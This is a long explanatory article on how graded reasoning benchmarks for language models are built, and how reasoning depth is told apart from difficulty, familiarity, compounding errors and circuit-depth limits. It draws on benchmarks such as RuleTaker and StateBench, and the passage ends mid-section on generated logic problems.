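# Measuring reasoning depth in language models: how graded benchmarks are built, and how depth, difficulty and familiarity are told apart

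## What reasoning depth means and how it distorts an average score

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue a passage. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark usually gives one number, accuracy, which is the share of questions a model gets right. Some benchmarks also grade each question by its reasoning depth, roughly the number of steps that must happen one after another to reach the answer. Researchers can then plot accuracy against depth, and it usually falls as depth increases. This fall is hard to interpret because deep questions also tend to differ from shallow ones in length, subject and form.

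Consider a text of three sentences. The ring is in the box. The box is in the suitcase. The suitcase is in the attic. One question about it can have depth one, two or three, depending on a single word:

- Which room is the suitcase in? Suitcase, attic: one step.
- Which room is the box in? Box, suitcase, attic: two steps.
- Which room is the ring in? Ring, box, suitcase, attic: three steps.

Each step needs the result of the one before it. But the attic is the only room in the text, so a solver that picks out the room gets all three questions right without following any chain. This is a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer that skips some of the intended steps. A second chain of objects ending in the cellar would block it, though a blind guess between the two rooms would then be right half the time.

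### Depth, hops, operations and size

The steps in answering a question can be drawn as points, with an arrow from one step to another whenever the second uses the result of the first. Reasoning depth is the number of steps on the longest path of arrows that ends at the answer. The drawing for the ring is a straight line, but drawings for other questions often branch. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the long-document benchmark LURCH, gives the question "Which film was released first, Bichunmoo or Musa?" A solver has to find one release year, find the other, and compare them. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the question takes three operations but has a depth of only two.

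| Question | Operation count | Reasoning depth |
|---|---|---|
| Which room is the suitcase in? | 1 | 1 |
| Which room is the ring in? | 3 | 3 |
| Which of two films came out first? | 3 | 2 |
| Which of ten films came out first? | 11 | 2 |

The operation count is the total number of steps, including those that could run in parallel. In the last row, picking the earliest of ten years counts as one step.

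A hop is one step that links two facts, such as going from a film to its director. In a plain chain, the number of hops equals the depth. But *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) calls the definition ambiguous, because a hop can mean a move between documents in one dataset and between paragraphs of a single document in another. Someone who counts documents will call the film question "two-hop" even though its lookups can be done in parallel.

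Puzzle size is also distinct from depth. If the story had a thousand more boxes, the suitcase question would still have depth one. In practice, size and depth often grow together. *ReEfBench* (2026), a benchmark of generated logic problems, needs roughly m^d premises to support a conclusion at depth d, where m is a fixed branching factor. With m = 2, that is about 8 premises at depth three and 64 at depth six. More premises increase the context length, which is the amount of text in the prompt, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Context length is then a confound, meaning that it changes along with depth and could itself cause the drop in accuracy.

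Depth also depends on how one solves the question. Some of the logic puzzles of Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, have more than 3,000 possible proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measures a proof by its longest branch from premise to conclusion, and for one goal it also sets out a "much simpler direct proof" of eight steps. The common remedy is to grade a question by its shallowest solution. If the given facts have depth 0, the depth of any derived statement s is

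d(s) = 1 + min over r of (max over p in r of d(p)),

where r runs over the ways of deriving s in a single inference and p over the premises each way uses. The maximum is there because an inference has to wait for its slowest premise, and the minimum because the solver may take the quickest route. *ReEfBench* defines depth as the smallest number of inference steps that yields a statement, which comes to the same thing if one "step" is a round in which every applicable rule fires at once.

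Within a single proof, the longest path is still the right one to measure. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) shows why with a puzzle in which a long chain of rules leads from "Fiona is green" to "Fiona is nice". A shorter path also connects the two, but it includes a rule that needs other premises, so the solver cannot reach the conclusion by that path alone.

The starting number is a convention. Qin and colleagues give depth one to an answer that a solver reads straight from the text, as does the ring example. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey*, do not count plain lookup as reasoning. They define an inference as a single step that produces a single conclusion from some premises. By that count, the suitcase question has depth zero. Papers on the same task can also differ. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) notes that its depths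 are one lower than those in earlier work on the same kind of graph. "Depth five" may therefore mean different amounts of work in two papers.

### A short history

Graded tests of this kind are about a decade old. Weston, Bordes and colleagues released bAbI in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). It has twenty tasks built on simulated stories, three of which require the reader to combine one, two and three supporting facts respectively. The stories get longer as depth increases, averaging 6, 15.5 and 51.9 sentences in those three tasks, according to *What's my model inside of?* (2024). For *HotpotQA* (2018), Yang, Qi and colleagues collected about 113,000 questions from crowd workers, each based on a pair of Wikipedia paragraphs. Some are chained questions, and others are side-by-side comparisons like the one about the films. Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues wrote family stories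 for *CLUTRR* (2019) in which 2 to 10 stated relations link two people. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson generated RuleTaker in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020), using small sets of facts and rules in template English with true-or-false questions. *ProofWriter* added written proofs to the same puzzles, and both stop at five proof steps. Such limits are now too low for some research. In *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), a learned component gets every CLUTRR story of five to ten relations right when it receives the family graph instead of the text, so the paper uses chains of hundreds of template statements to test greater lengths.

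### Depth, difficulty and familiarity

Difficulty is how often a given set of models or people get a question wrong, whatever the reason. The early benchmarks show why it should not be equated with depth, as it is in work cited by Mavi and colleagues that measures a question's difficulty by its number of hops.

Sinha and colleagues tested people on CLUTRR stories. Crowd workers under time pressure scored above 70 percent on chains of up to three relations and 40 to 50 percent on longer ones, while trained annotators with unlimited time got everything right. The stories had the same depth for both groups, so a difficulty figure means little without knowing who was tested.

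In *HotpotQA*, Yang and colleagues built a hard test set by removing the roughly 60 percent of multi-hop questions that a 2018 model answered correctly and with high confidence. When they checked samples by hand, about 93 percent of the removed questions needed more than one hop, compared with 92 percent of those they kept. The questions that were hard for this model were therefore no more likely to need a second hop than the easy ones.

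A question can be deep and still be easy. Clark and colleagues trained a model on RuleTaker puzzles of every depth up to five, and it scored between 98 and 100 percent at each depth. They trained another copy only on puzzles that need a lookup. It scored 100 percent on lookups, 58 percent at depth one, 34 percent at depth two and 11 percent at depth five, which is far worse than guessing. It had probably learned to treat anything the text does not state as false, which works for every lookup but fails on statements that follow only by inference.

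A question can also be shallow but hard. On bAbI, a memory network (a model that searches stored sentences for up to two relevant facts) scored 100 percent on the task with two supporting facts, but 47 percent on yes/no questions that need only one. Weston and colleagues traced the failure to the model's scoring function, which could not match a question, a fact and a yes-or-no answer at once. The score reached 100 percent after they added a nonlinear matching function along with their other extensions.

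Current models show the same unevenness. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) tests models on tasks with different structures at matched step counts. On two of the tasks, frontier models have a per-step accuracy (the probability of getting a step right when every earlier step was right) between 0.92 and 0.99, and they retain meaningful accuracy after 50 steps. On a task about chains of social relations, every model's accuracy collapses beyond five steps. The best model's horizon length on that task, the number of steps at which success on the whole task falls to 50 percent, is about 4.7.

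Familiarity is how closely a question, its facts or its form resemble a model's training data, so the same question can be more familiar to one model than to another. The RuleTaker result partly reflects familiarity, since the questions stayed the same and only the training puzzles changed. Familiarity is harder to detect when questions use real facts. A model that has read a list of films in order of release can answer the question about Bichunmoo and Musa from memory, in one step. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore drop any question whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer it from a learned link between the actress and the United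 States, without using the year.

### What an average hides

A benchmark's overall accuracy is a weighted average, A = Σ w(d) · a(d), where a(d) is the model's accuracy at depth d and w(d) is the share of questions at that depth. The accuracies depend on the model, but the weights are set by whoever assembled the test.

Suppose model P scores 95 percent at depth one and 50 percent at depth four, and model Q scores 90 percent and 40 percent. P is better at both depths. Now suppose their developers report results on different tests, each containing only questions at these two depths.

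| | Test with one-fifth shallow questions | Test with four-fifths shallow questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 50 = **59** | 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86 |
| Model Q | 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50 | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = **80** |

If P's developer publishes the 59 and Q's developer publishes the 80, Q looks better by 21 points, even though P scores higher on each test taken alone. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it can happen without error or bad faith.

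Giving every model the same test removes the reversal, but the average still loses information. On a test with equal shares of the two depths, P and a model that scores 75 and 70 percent both average 72.5 percent, though someone with deep problems to solve should much prefer the second model. In RuleTaker, the model trained only on lookups answers every lookup correctly but gets about nine in ten questions wrong at depths four and five. Because lookups make up almost a third of the test, it scores 53.5 percent overall, which is close to what guessing would score on true-or-false questions.

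### Correcting for guesses

Accuracy also depends on how many answers there are to choose from. The score that guessing would earn is the chance level: 50 percent for true-or-false questions, 25 percent for four options, and close to zero when the model has to produce a name or a number. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest, succeeding at rate g. Its accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)g, and solving for k gives

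k = (a − g)/(1 − g).

Corrected for guessing, an accuracy of 75 percent becomes 50 percent on a true-or-false test and 67 percent on a four-option test. School examiners have long used the same correction in another form. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, describes subtracting a fraction of the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. With m equally likely options, that fraction is 1/(m − 1), and dividing the result by the number of questions gives k.

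The correction for guessing matters most for the deepest problems. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests frontier models on two-answer logic problems. All of them score near the top of the scale on the shallowest problems, and beyond depth 10 several approach 50 percent. On an uncorrected plot it could look as if these models still solve half of the deepest problems, when the corrected scores show that they solve about none. A change of question format can have the opposite effect and make a model seem to get worse with depth when it hasn't. If the shallow questions are true-or-false and the deep ones need a written answer, a model that knows half the answers at each depth and guesses the rest will score 75 percent on the shallow questions and 50 on the deep ones. Its score falls 25 points even though it knows the same share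 of answers at both depths.

The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, but real models can have partial knowledge. A model that can rule out two of four options guesses correctly 50 percent of the time, not 25, so the formula overestimates how many answers it knows. For RuleTaker's lookup-only model at depth five, the formula gives −78 percent. A model can't know a negative share of the answers, but the result is still useful because only a systematic mistake produces a score so far below chance.

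The correction also doesn't detect shortcuts. At depth five, Tafjord and colleagues' model answers 99.3 percent of questions correctly, but only 86.4 percent of its proofs are entirely correct, down from 99.6 percent at depth zero. Part of that drop occurs because a single error makes the whole proof count as wrong, and longer proofs leave more chances for error. Even so, some of the correct answers came with faulty proofs.

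### Direct answers and reasoning traces

A model can give a direct answer, or it can first write out its working in a reasoning trace. To answer directly, it has to combine the steps in its internal computation. With a trace, it can write down an intermediate result, such as "the ring is in the suitcase", and continue from there. The same question therefore tests how many steps the model can combine internally if it answers directly, but how reliably it carries out a written procedure if it writes a trace.

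The gap between direct answers and answers with reasoning traces can be very large. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tested three older open models in both modes, allowing at most 64 tokens for a direct answer to a mathematics problem and 2,048 for a trace. The largest, Qwen-2.5-32B, scored 32 percent on the competition problems of the MATH benchmark with direct answers and 87 percent with traces. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark, the two modes differed by less than a point, though Kurtulush cautions that the models may have met its questions in training. Within benchmarks, direct accuracy fell steadily as depth rose, while accuracy with traces stayed roughly flat.

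Newer models can do more reasoning without writing out the steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests them on questions that chain together facts they already know, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon). Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of the two-hop questions and 34 percent of the three-hop questions right.

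A flat curve with reasoning traces may only mean that the test stops too early. The frontier models on the Prolog benchmark could reason at length, but most of their scores still declined sharply after depth 10. GPT-5.5's score held steady until depth 16 and then fell too, even though the prompts were well within the length it can accept.

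## Theory: compounding errors and the limits of a fixed number of layers

Accuracy would fall with depth even if a model did every step equally well, because a longer chain has more steps where an error can occur. When a model answers directly, without writing out intermediate steps, it is also limited by its fixed number of layers, which restricts how much computation it can do in sequence before it produces output. Compounding errors predict a smooth decline in accuracy, while the layer limit predicts failure beyond some length, however accurate the model is at each step.

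### The compounding law

Suppose a question takes N steps, one after another. Let p₁ be the chance of getting the first step right, p₂ the chance of getting the second right given that the first was right, and so on. The chance of getting them all right is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds however the errors depend on one another. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies it to multi-hop questions.

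The compounding law adds some assumptions. Per-step accuracy has the same value p at every step and for every question, the model never repairs an error, and a chain containing an error never reaches the right answer by luck. Accuracy is then

a(N) = p^N.

The horizon length H at success level s is the number of steps at which p^H = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

H = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Per-step accuracy | Steps at 50 percent success | Steps at 90 percent success |
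|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 21 |

When per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the 50 percent horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. A horizon of 8 steps requires a p of 0.917, 16 steps requires 0.958, 32 requires 0.979 and 64 requires 0.989, so each doubling takes a smaller gain in p than the one before. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that progress can therefore appear to slow on a single-step benchmark while the length of task a model can finish keeps doubling.

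The law also explains some cases where a model seems to lose an ability suddenly as problems get larger, even though its error rate per step stays the same. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, takes 2^n − 1 moves with n discs, so ten discs take 1,023. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) calculates that a model with an error rate of only 0.1 percent per move would finish the ten-disc puzzle 36 percent of the time. By the same formula, it would succeed 60 percent of the time with nine discs and 2 percent with twelve.

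The values of p and N depend on what counts as a step, so *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the law for "a chosen decomposition into N steps". Twenty steps at 0.99 and ten double steps at 0.98 describe the same performance, but the horizon is 69 in the first case and 34 in the second. Horizons from two benchmarks are therefore comparable only if the benchmarks use comparable steps.

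*When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) derives the same curve from different assumptions. It proposes that an ideal reasoning model's chance of getting two unrelated questions both right should equal the product of its accuracies on each, and that accuracy should never rise with the number of steps. Under certain conditions, these two properties imply that the logarithm of accuracy falls in proportion to the number of steps. Whether real models meet this standard has to be tested.

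### Does per-step accuracy stay constant?

The error rate per step often does not stay constant. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) asked models to reorder a list by swapping neighbouring items, writing down the list after every swap. Depth was the smallest number of swaps needed. On 5,000 puzzles attempted by GPT-4o, a statistical test rejected a constant error rate in favour of one that rises along the chain. The fitted rate starts at about 2 percent and grows by a tenth of a percentage point with each step. The table compares this with a constant rate of 3.1 percent, chosen because it gives the same 50 percent horizon.

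| Depth | GPT-4o's measured accuracy | Constant error rate | Rising error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78 | 73 | 77 |
| 22 | about 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 34 | 39 | 34 |
| 41–50 | 14 | 24 | 14 |

The researchers fitted the rising rate to these results, so its good fit is expected. The two laws match at the horizon but differ by ten points at twice that depth, so a horizon length alone is not enough to distinguish them.

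The length of the chain may explain only part of the rise in the error rate. The puzzles use lists of 8, 12 and 16 items. A list of eight items needs at most 28 swaps of neighbours, so every deeper puzzle has a longer list, which may be harder to copy correctly at each step. Guo and colleagues also capped visible output at 8,192 tokens, and they acknowledge that some of the deepest attempts may have reached that limit before finishing.

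*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that earlier steps affected the error rate of later ones, even in repetitive tasks where every step is of the same kind. Accuracy held up at first as the tasks grew longer, then dropped quickly. Several formulas with a rising error rate put the drop at nearly the same length, with a median disagreement of 6 percent, so it is clearer where accuracy drops than which formula is correct. In a running-sum experiment, Sinha, Arun and colleagues also saw per-step accuracy decline. It declined further when the model's earlier output contained mistakes, except in recent reasoning models.

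### Errors that make further errors more likely

If p is the constant per-step accuracy after a correct history, the chance of N correct steps in a row is p^N, even when one mistake makes another more likely. In their puzzle traces, Guo and colleagues found an error rate of 0.031 after a correct step and 0.089 after a wrong one. A perfect run has no steps that follow an error, so the second rate doesn't affect its probability. With a constant error rate of 0.031 after correct steps, the chance of 22 correct steps in a row is 0.969^22, or 50 percent.

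The higher rate adds errors to runs that have already failed, so they drift further from the truth. It also inflates estimates of p made by counting every wrong step in every trace. With the measured rates, this effect is slight. About 3.3 percent of the steps in a long trace would be wrong, which predicts a 48 percent success rate over 22 steps when the true rate is 50 percent. If half of all steps after an error were also wrong, the overall share of wrong steps would be 5.8 percent, and the predicted success rate would fall to 27 percent with the true rate unchanged.

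If each of L steps has error rate ε and the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is (1 − ε)^L. For the same error rate, positively correlated errors raise that chance, because they are concentrated in fewer runs and leave more runs perfect. If two steps are each wrong 10 percent of the time, both are right in 81 percent of runs when the errors are independent and in 90 percent when the errors always occur together. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* mistakenly treats (1 − ε)^L as an upper bound on success, on the grounds that positively correlated errors can only lower the success rate.

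Guo and colleagues measured an error rate of 0.031 for steps where the immediately preceding step was correct, but the law requires the rate for steps where every preceding step was correct. The two rates can differ if a model makes a mistake, takes a correct step from the wrong position and then makes another mistake.

### Can a model recover from an error?

A model that writes a reasoning trace can often recover from an error, whereas the law treats the first error as fatal. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) inserts errors into a model's own output and checks whether the model still reaches the right answer. With its reasoning mode switched off, Qwen3-14B was able to repair most of these errors but seldom did so unprompted. It recovered 12 percent of the time on its own and 87 percent of the time when the experimenters appended the word "Wait", which was slightly more often than the same model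 in reasoning mode.

A model may also recover from an error without any sign of it in the trace. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment that planted errors in the working of three DeepSeek-R1 models on grade-school mathematics. In 55 to 78 percent of cases, the final answer was right although the planted error remained in the text, while explicit corrections appeared in fewer than 6 percent. The effect persisted on newly written problems, so memorised answers do not explain it. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, openly backtracked and recovered in 43 percent of the grade-school cases and 82 percent of harder ones.

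The law can allow for repair if we replace the error rate per step, ε, with the rate of unrepaired errors, ε(1 − r), where r is the share of errors the model repairs. An error rate of 1 percent gives a 50 percent horizon of 69 steps without repair and about 346 steps if the model repairs four errors in five. A value of p estimated from final answers already includes these repairs, so it can be the same whether the model rarely errs or often recovers, and it will not match a count of errors in the trace.

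### How mixed questions bend the curve

Even if the law held exactly for every question, it would generally fail for a benchmark as a whole. Suppose half the questions have a per-step accuracy of 0.99 and the other half 0.80, perhaps because the second half use less familiar facts. The average per-step accuracy is 0.895.

| Steps | Easy half | Hard half | Whole test | Prediction from 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
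| 1 | 99 | 80 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| 5 | 95 | 33 | 64 | 57 |
| 10 | 90 | 11 | 51 | 33 |
| 20 | 82 | 1 | 41 | 11 |
| 40 | 67 | 0 | 33 | 1 |

At 20 steps, the model scores 41 percent on the test, nearly four times the prediction. By then it fails almost all of the hard questions, so the rest of the curve mostly reflects the easy ones. Between 20 and 40 steps, the whole-test score falls as though per-step accuracy were 0.989. Someone who saw only this curve might think the model became more accurate at each step as the chains grew longer. The 50 percent horizon is about 10 steps for the whole test, but 69 for the easy half and 3 for the hard half.

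For any mixture of questions with different values of p, the average of p^N is at least as large as the average p raised to the power N, so mixing makes the curve flatter than the simple law predicts. An error rate that rises along the chain makes the curve steeper. These effects can cancel, so a benchmark may produce a perfect exponential curve even if no question in it has a constant p. Researchers therefore cannot infer the per-step law from an aggregate curve alone and need records of individual steps, grouped by the kind of question.

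### Why the number of layers matters

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, letting each position gather information from others and then transforming the result. A longer prompt adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers. The model produces a direct one-token answer in a single pass. If that answer depends on a long sequence of operations, the model has to fit them all into that pass or find a way to do many at once.

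Computer scientists study this restriction with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Two classes of problem matter here:

- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, however long the input. *Improved Circuit Lower Bounds and Quantum-Classical Separations* (2024) gives the usual definition: the gates compute AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote over any number of inputs, and their number grows only polynomially with input length. Such circuits can count, add, multiply and sort.
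- **NC1** contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs and the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. It includes everything in TC0.

A standard example of a hard problem in NC1 is to follow a ball under one of five cups while someone swaps the cups. Following 64,000 swaps one at a time takes a chain of depth 64,000. But a solver can first work out the combined effect of swaps one and two, of swaps three and four, and so on, and then combine those results in pairs. After 16 rounds it has the combined effect of all 64,000. The necessary depth grows very slowly with the number of swaps, but a circuit of constant depth cannot add rounds as the sequence gets longer.

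Most complexity theorists believe that no cleverer method gets round this, which would make TC0 strictly smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it. One obstacle is that the main techniques for proving such limits fail against TC0, as Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in the 1990s. The question matters here because researchers have proved that an idealised transformer, one whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the prompt length, can solve only problems in TC0. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer can follow the five cups through arbitrarily many swaps and answer directly, but this argument for a limit fails if the two classes are the same.

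Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related conjecture, Valiant's VP ≠ VNP, on November 23, 2026. That conjecture concerns circuits that add and multiply, and its proof does not settle whether TC0 equals NC1.

### What a reasoning trace adds

When a model writes a token and reads it back, the result of one pass becomes input to the next. A trace of a thousand tokens allows a thousand passes in sequence, so the limit on a single pass no longer applies to the whole computation. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves a converse, that if a trace raises accuracy above what a shallow circuit can achieve, no shallow circuit could have generated that trace. The trace's later tokens must depend on earlier ones, in a chain that grows with the input. In the paper's experiments, removing the traces returned reasoning models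 to a baseline, and a trace of limited length helped less as the problems grew.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify the limit for particular models. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps, and they released a program that calculates an upper bound on it. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies the method to Gemma 4 26B A4B, an open Google model, and obtains a bound of 21,235 operations for an input of 256,000 tokens. These are elementary operations inside the network, and a single hop between two facts may use many of them, so the figure does not mean that the model can take 21,235 reasoning steps before it writes anything.

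### StateBench: equal numbers of steps, different computations

Ai2's *StateBench*, released on November 3, 2026, tests how well language models keep track of values that change over a long text. The accompanying paper, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), sorts such problems into four levels by the kind of update they allow and gives the levels names from algebra.

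| Level | Update allowed | In code | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Set once, never changed | `let x = 4` | A date of birth |
| Aperiodic | Replaced by a stated value | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | A thermostat setting |
| Soluble | Changed relative to its own value | `x = x + 5` | The score in a game |
| General finite | Takes another variable's value | `x = y`, or a swap | A ball under shuffled cups |

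The researchers first generate a problem at the hardest level and then derive the other three from it. Suppose a starts at 8 and b at 11, and one update in the general version is b = a, which copies a into b. In its place, the soluble version has b = b − 3, the aperiodic version has b = 8, and the r-trivial version has b = 11, which restates b's starting value. All four versions have the same number of variables and distinct values, with updates at the same positions. Their median prompt lengths are close, between 1,160 and 1,340 tokens. The problems have up to 64,000 updates.

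Even so, the four versions require very different work. At the first two levels, a solver only has to find one statement, and no update depends on another. The longest chain of dependent updates reaches about 21,300 at the soluble level and about 32,100 at the general level. Sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a value could change the final result, has a median of 0.08 at the first two levels and about 0.75 at the other two. An early error therefore usually affects the result on a soluble problem, but on an aperiodic one a later update usually overwrites it.

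Additions, unlike swaps, can be done in any order without changing the result. A solver can add up all the changes at once, which is why constant-depth circuits can handle soluble problems however long the chain. In the paper's theory, standard transformers with fixed numerical precision can solve only r-trivial problems. An idealised version whose precision grows with the logarithm of the length can solve every soluble problem but nothing beyond that level, provided TC0 and NC1 differ. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that updates a running memory at each token, can handle all four levels if its updates can reverse the sign of part of that memory.

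To test these predictions, the team trained small models of 275 million parameters on problems with 8 to 256 updates and tested them on up to 64,000. Transformers learned the r-trivial and aperiodic problems at the training lengths but lost accuracy on longer ones, either immediately or at about ten times the training length, depending on how they encoded position. They did not fully learn the general level even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet models solved the first three levels at every length. They also learned the general level, but the more flexible version stayed accurate only to about ten times the training length, and the restricted version failed on anything longer than it had trained on. The restricted version's success on soluble problems surprised the researchers because earlier theory had ruled out some problems of that kind. They then proved that rounding errors in the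 arithmetic can make it able to solve them.

Open models trained on general text did worse. The two largest, Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, each have 7 billion parameters, and the hybrid includes Gated DeltaNet layers. Both did well on r-trivial problems and reached about 90 percent on aperiodic ones, but lost accuracy as the texts grew longer. On general problems, every open model scored at chance, one in five, at every length. Wording also affected accuracy. On r-trivial problems, the easiest in the set, small models were nearly perfect when the text followed the style of RULER, an established long-text benchmark, and close to chance when it described spreadsheet cells. Both versions used the same updates, so neither depth nor the kind of computation explains the gap.

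The frontier models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, had to write out the final values with no options to choose from. All did well on r-trivial and aperiodic problems, but on soluble and general ones they fell to chance level once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Grading these questions only by the number of updates would average the two groups together and show a moderate decline.

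### What theory cannot settle about a score

Compounding errors could easily produce the frontier models' failure on soluble problems. At roughly 15 to 25 tokens per update, 10,000 tokens hold some 400 to 700 updates. If every update mattered, a model would need a per-step accuracy between 0.998 and 0.999 to succeed half the time. The circuit argument does not predict the failure, because constant-depth circuits can solve soluble problems and a model that reasons in writing is not confined to a single pass. Compounding errors are a plausible explanation, but the final scores cannot confirm it, because they would look the same if the models had lost track of a long text or stopped working through it too soon.

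The theorems also concern what happens as inputs grow without limit, but benchmark inputs are finite. If each layer could merge results in pairs, 16 layers would be enough for 64,000 swaps, and many current models have more layers than that. Kurtulush discusses a theorem that doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. It shows that a transformer with L layers must fail at a certain chain of L dependent lookups when H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where H is the number of attention heads in a layer, d the size of each head, p the number of bits per value and n the length of the prompt. With 32 heads of size 128 and 16-bit values, even a one-layer model would reach this limit only at a prompt of about 10^77 tokens. Kurtulush therefore treats the theorem as motivation for his experiments rather than as a forecast.

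Even when a proof shows that some setting of a network's weights solves a problem, training may not find those weights. Olmo Hybrid's design can in principle handle general state tracking, yet the trained model scored at chance. It takes training experiments to find out how many layers and examples a model needs to learn a given number of hops.

Some theories predict a collapse at realistic lengths, but only with extra assumptions. Wan and colleagues derive a ceiling on accuracy of (C + 1)/β, where C is the information a model's output can carry and β is the uncertainty about the answer given the question and the text. If the text fully determines the answer, β is zero and the formula places no limit on accuracy. To predict a collapse, they assume that β grows in proportion to the length of the text and exponentially with the number of hops. Their curves closely match the results of two Qwen3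 models, but because the parameters were fitted, the match supports the assumed formula for β more than the theorem.

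## Generated problems whose depth is set by a program

A generator is a program that writes new problems along with their answers. The researcher sets the depth, and the generator can produce thousands of problems of that depth about things that don't exist, so no model can recall the answers from its training data. If the problems differ only in depth and accuracy falls as depth rises, depth must be the cause. But simple generators change several other properties along with depth, and most of the work in building a good generator is holding those properties constant.

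### Building a solution of a chosen depth

A generator starts from a rule system, which fixes the kinds of statement that can appear and the inferences that count as one step. Take a system with facts such as "Max is a zorp", rules such as "every zorp is a blick", and one kind of inference, which applies a rule to a fact. To make a problem of depth three, the program can begin with the conclusion and work backwards. "Max is a fendle" would follow from "Max is a dax" and "every dax is a fendle", and "Max is a dax" would follow from two further statements. After three rounds the program stops and presents the remaining statements as the premises:

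> Max is a zorp. Every zorp is a blick. Every blick is a dax. Every dax is a fendle. Is Max a fendle?

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) builds its problems backwards in this way. Most problems would be shallow if the rules were written at random and the questions asked about whatever followed from them, though that method would be simpler. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) points out that the number of paths in random sets of rules falls exponentially with path length, so its dataset has to be balanced by depth afterwards.

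A planted proof of depth three guarantees that a solver can reach the answer in three steps, but there may be a quicker way. Suppose the solver may also merge two rules, so that "every zorp is a blick" and "every blick is a dax" give "every zorp is a dax". A chain of five rules then has 42 different proofs, and no single inference appears in all of them. The chain also becomes shallower, because a solver can merge neighbours in pairs, as with the cup swaps, and finish in three rounds instead of five.

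Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, counted the mandatory steps in each problem, meaning the inferences that every possible proof contains. *ProofWriter* problems labelled depth five have 4.7 mandatory steps on average. Problems with the same label in FLD×2, a corpus used for both training and testing, average only 2.1. An accuracy curve for FLD×2 therefore covers a much narrower range of mandatory steps than its depth labels suggest.

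Their own generator works backwards, avoids combinations of rules known to create shortcuts, and rejects any problem in which a solver could skip a planned step. Every planned step is therefore mandatory, but only for a solver limited to the listed rules, since extra rules may allow a shorter route. The number of mandatory steps also measures operations rather than depth. The team's propositional problems average 13.3 mandatory steps, but their shallowest proofs average only 7.4 levels.

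### Turning the solution into text

The next stage gives the symbols names. If the names are real words, a model can answer from what it already knows instead of from the premises. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote the same logical structures as text about four topics. DeepSeek-V3.2, in its reasoning mode, solved 97 percent of the problems about universities but 78 percent of those about mathematics, where it tended to bring in outside facts. Invented names prevent this, but they can make problems harder at every depth. Juran and colleagues confirmed that the block-stacking puzzles in Blocksworld have exactly the same structure as a version with different vocabulary. Earlier models had scored up to 63 percent on the original and under 5 percent on the renamed version.

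Even meaningless names can reveal information about a problem. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) replaced the labels A, B and C from an early version of their benchmark with random labels, because alphabetical order revealed the order of the chain.

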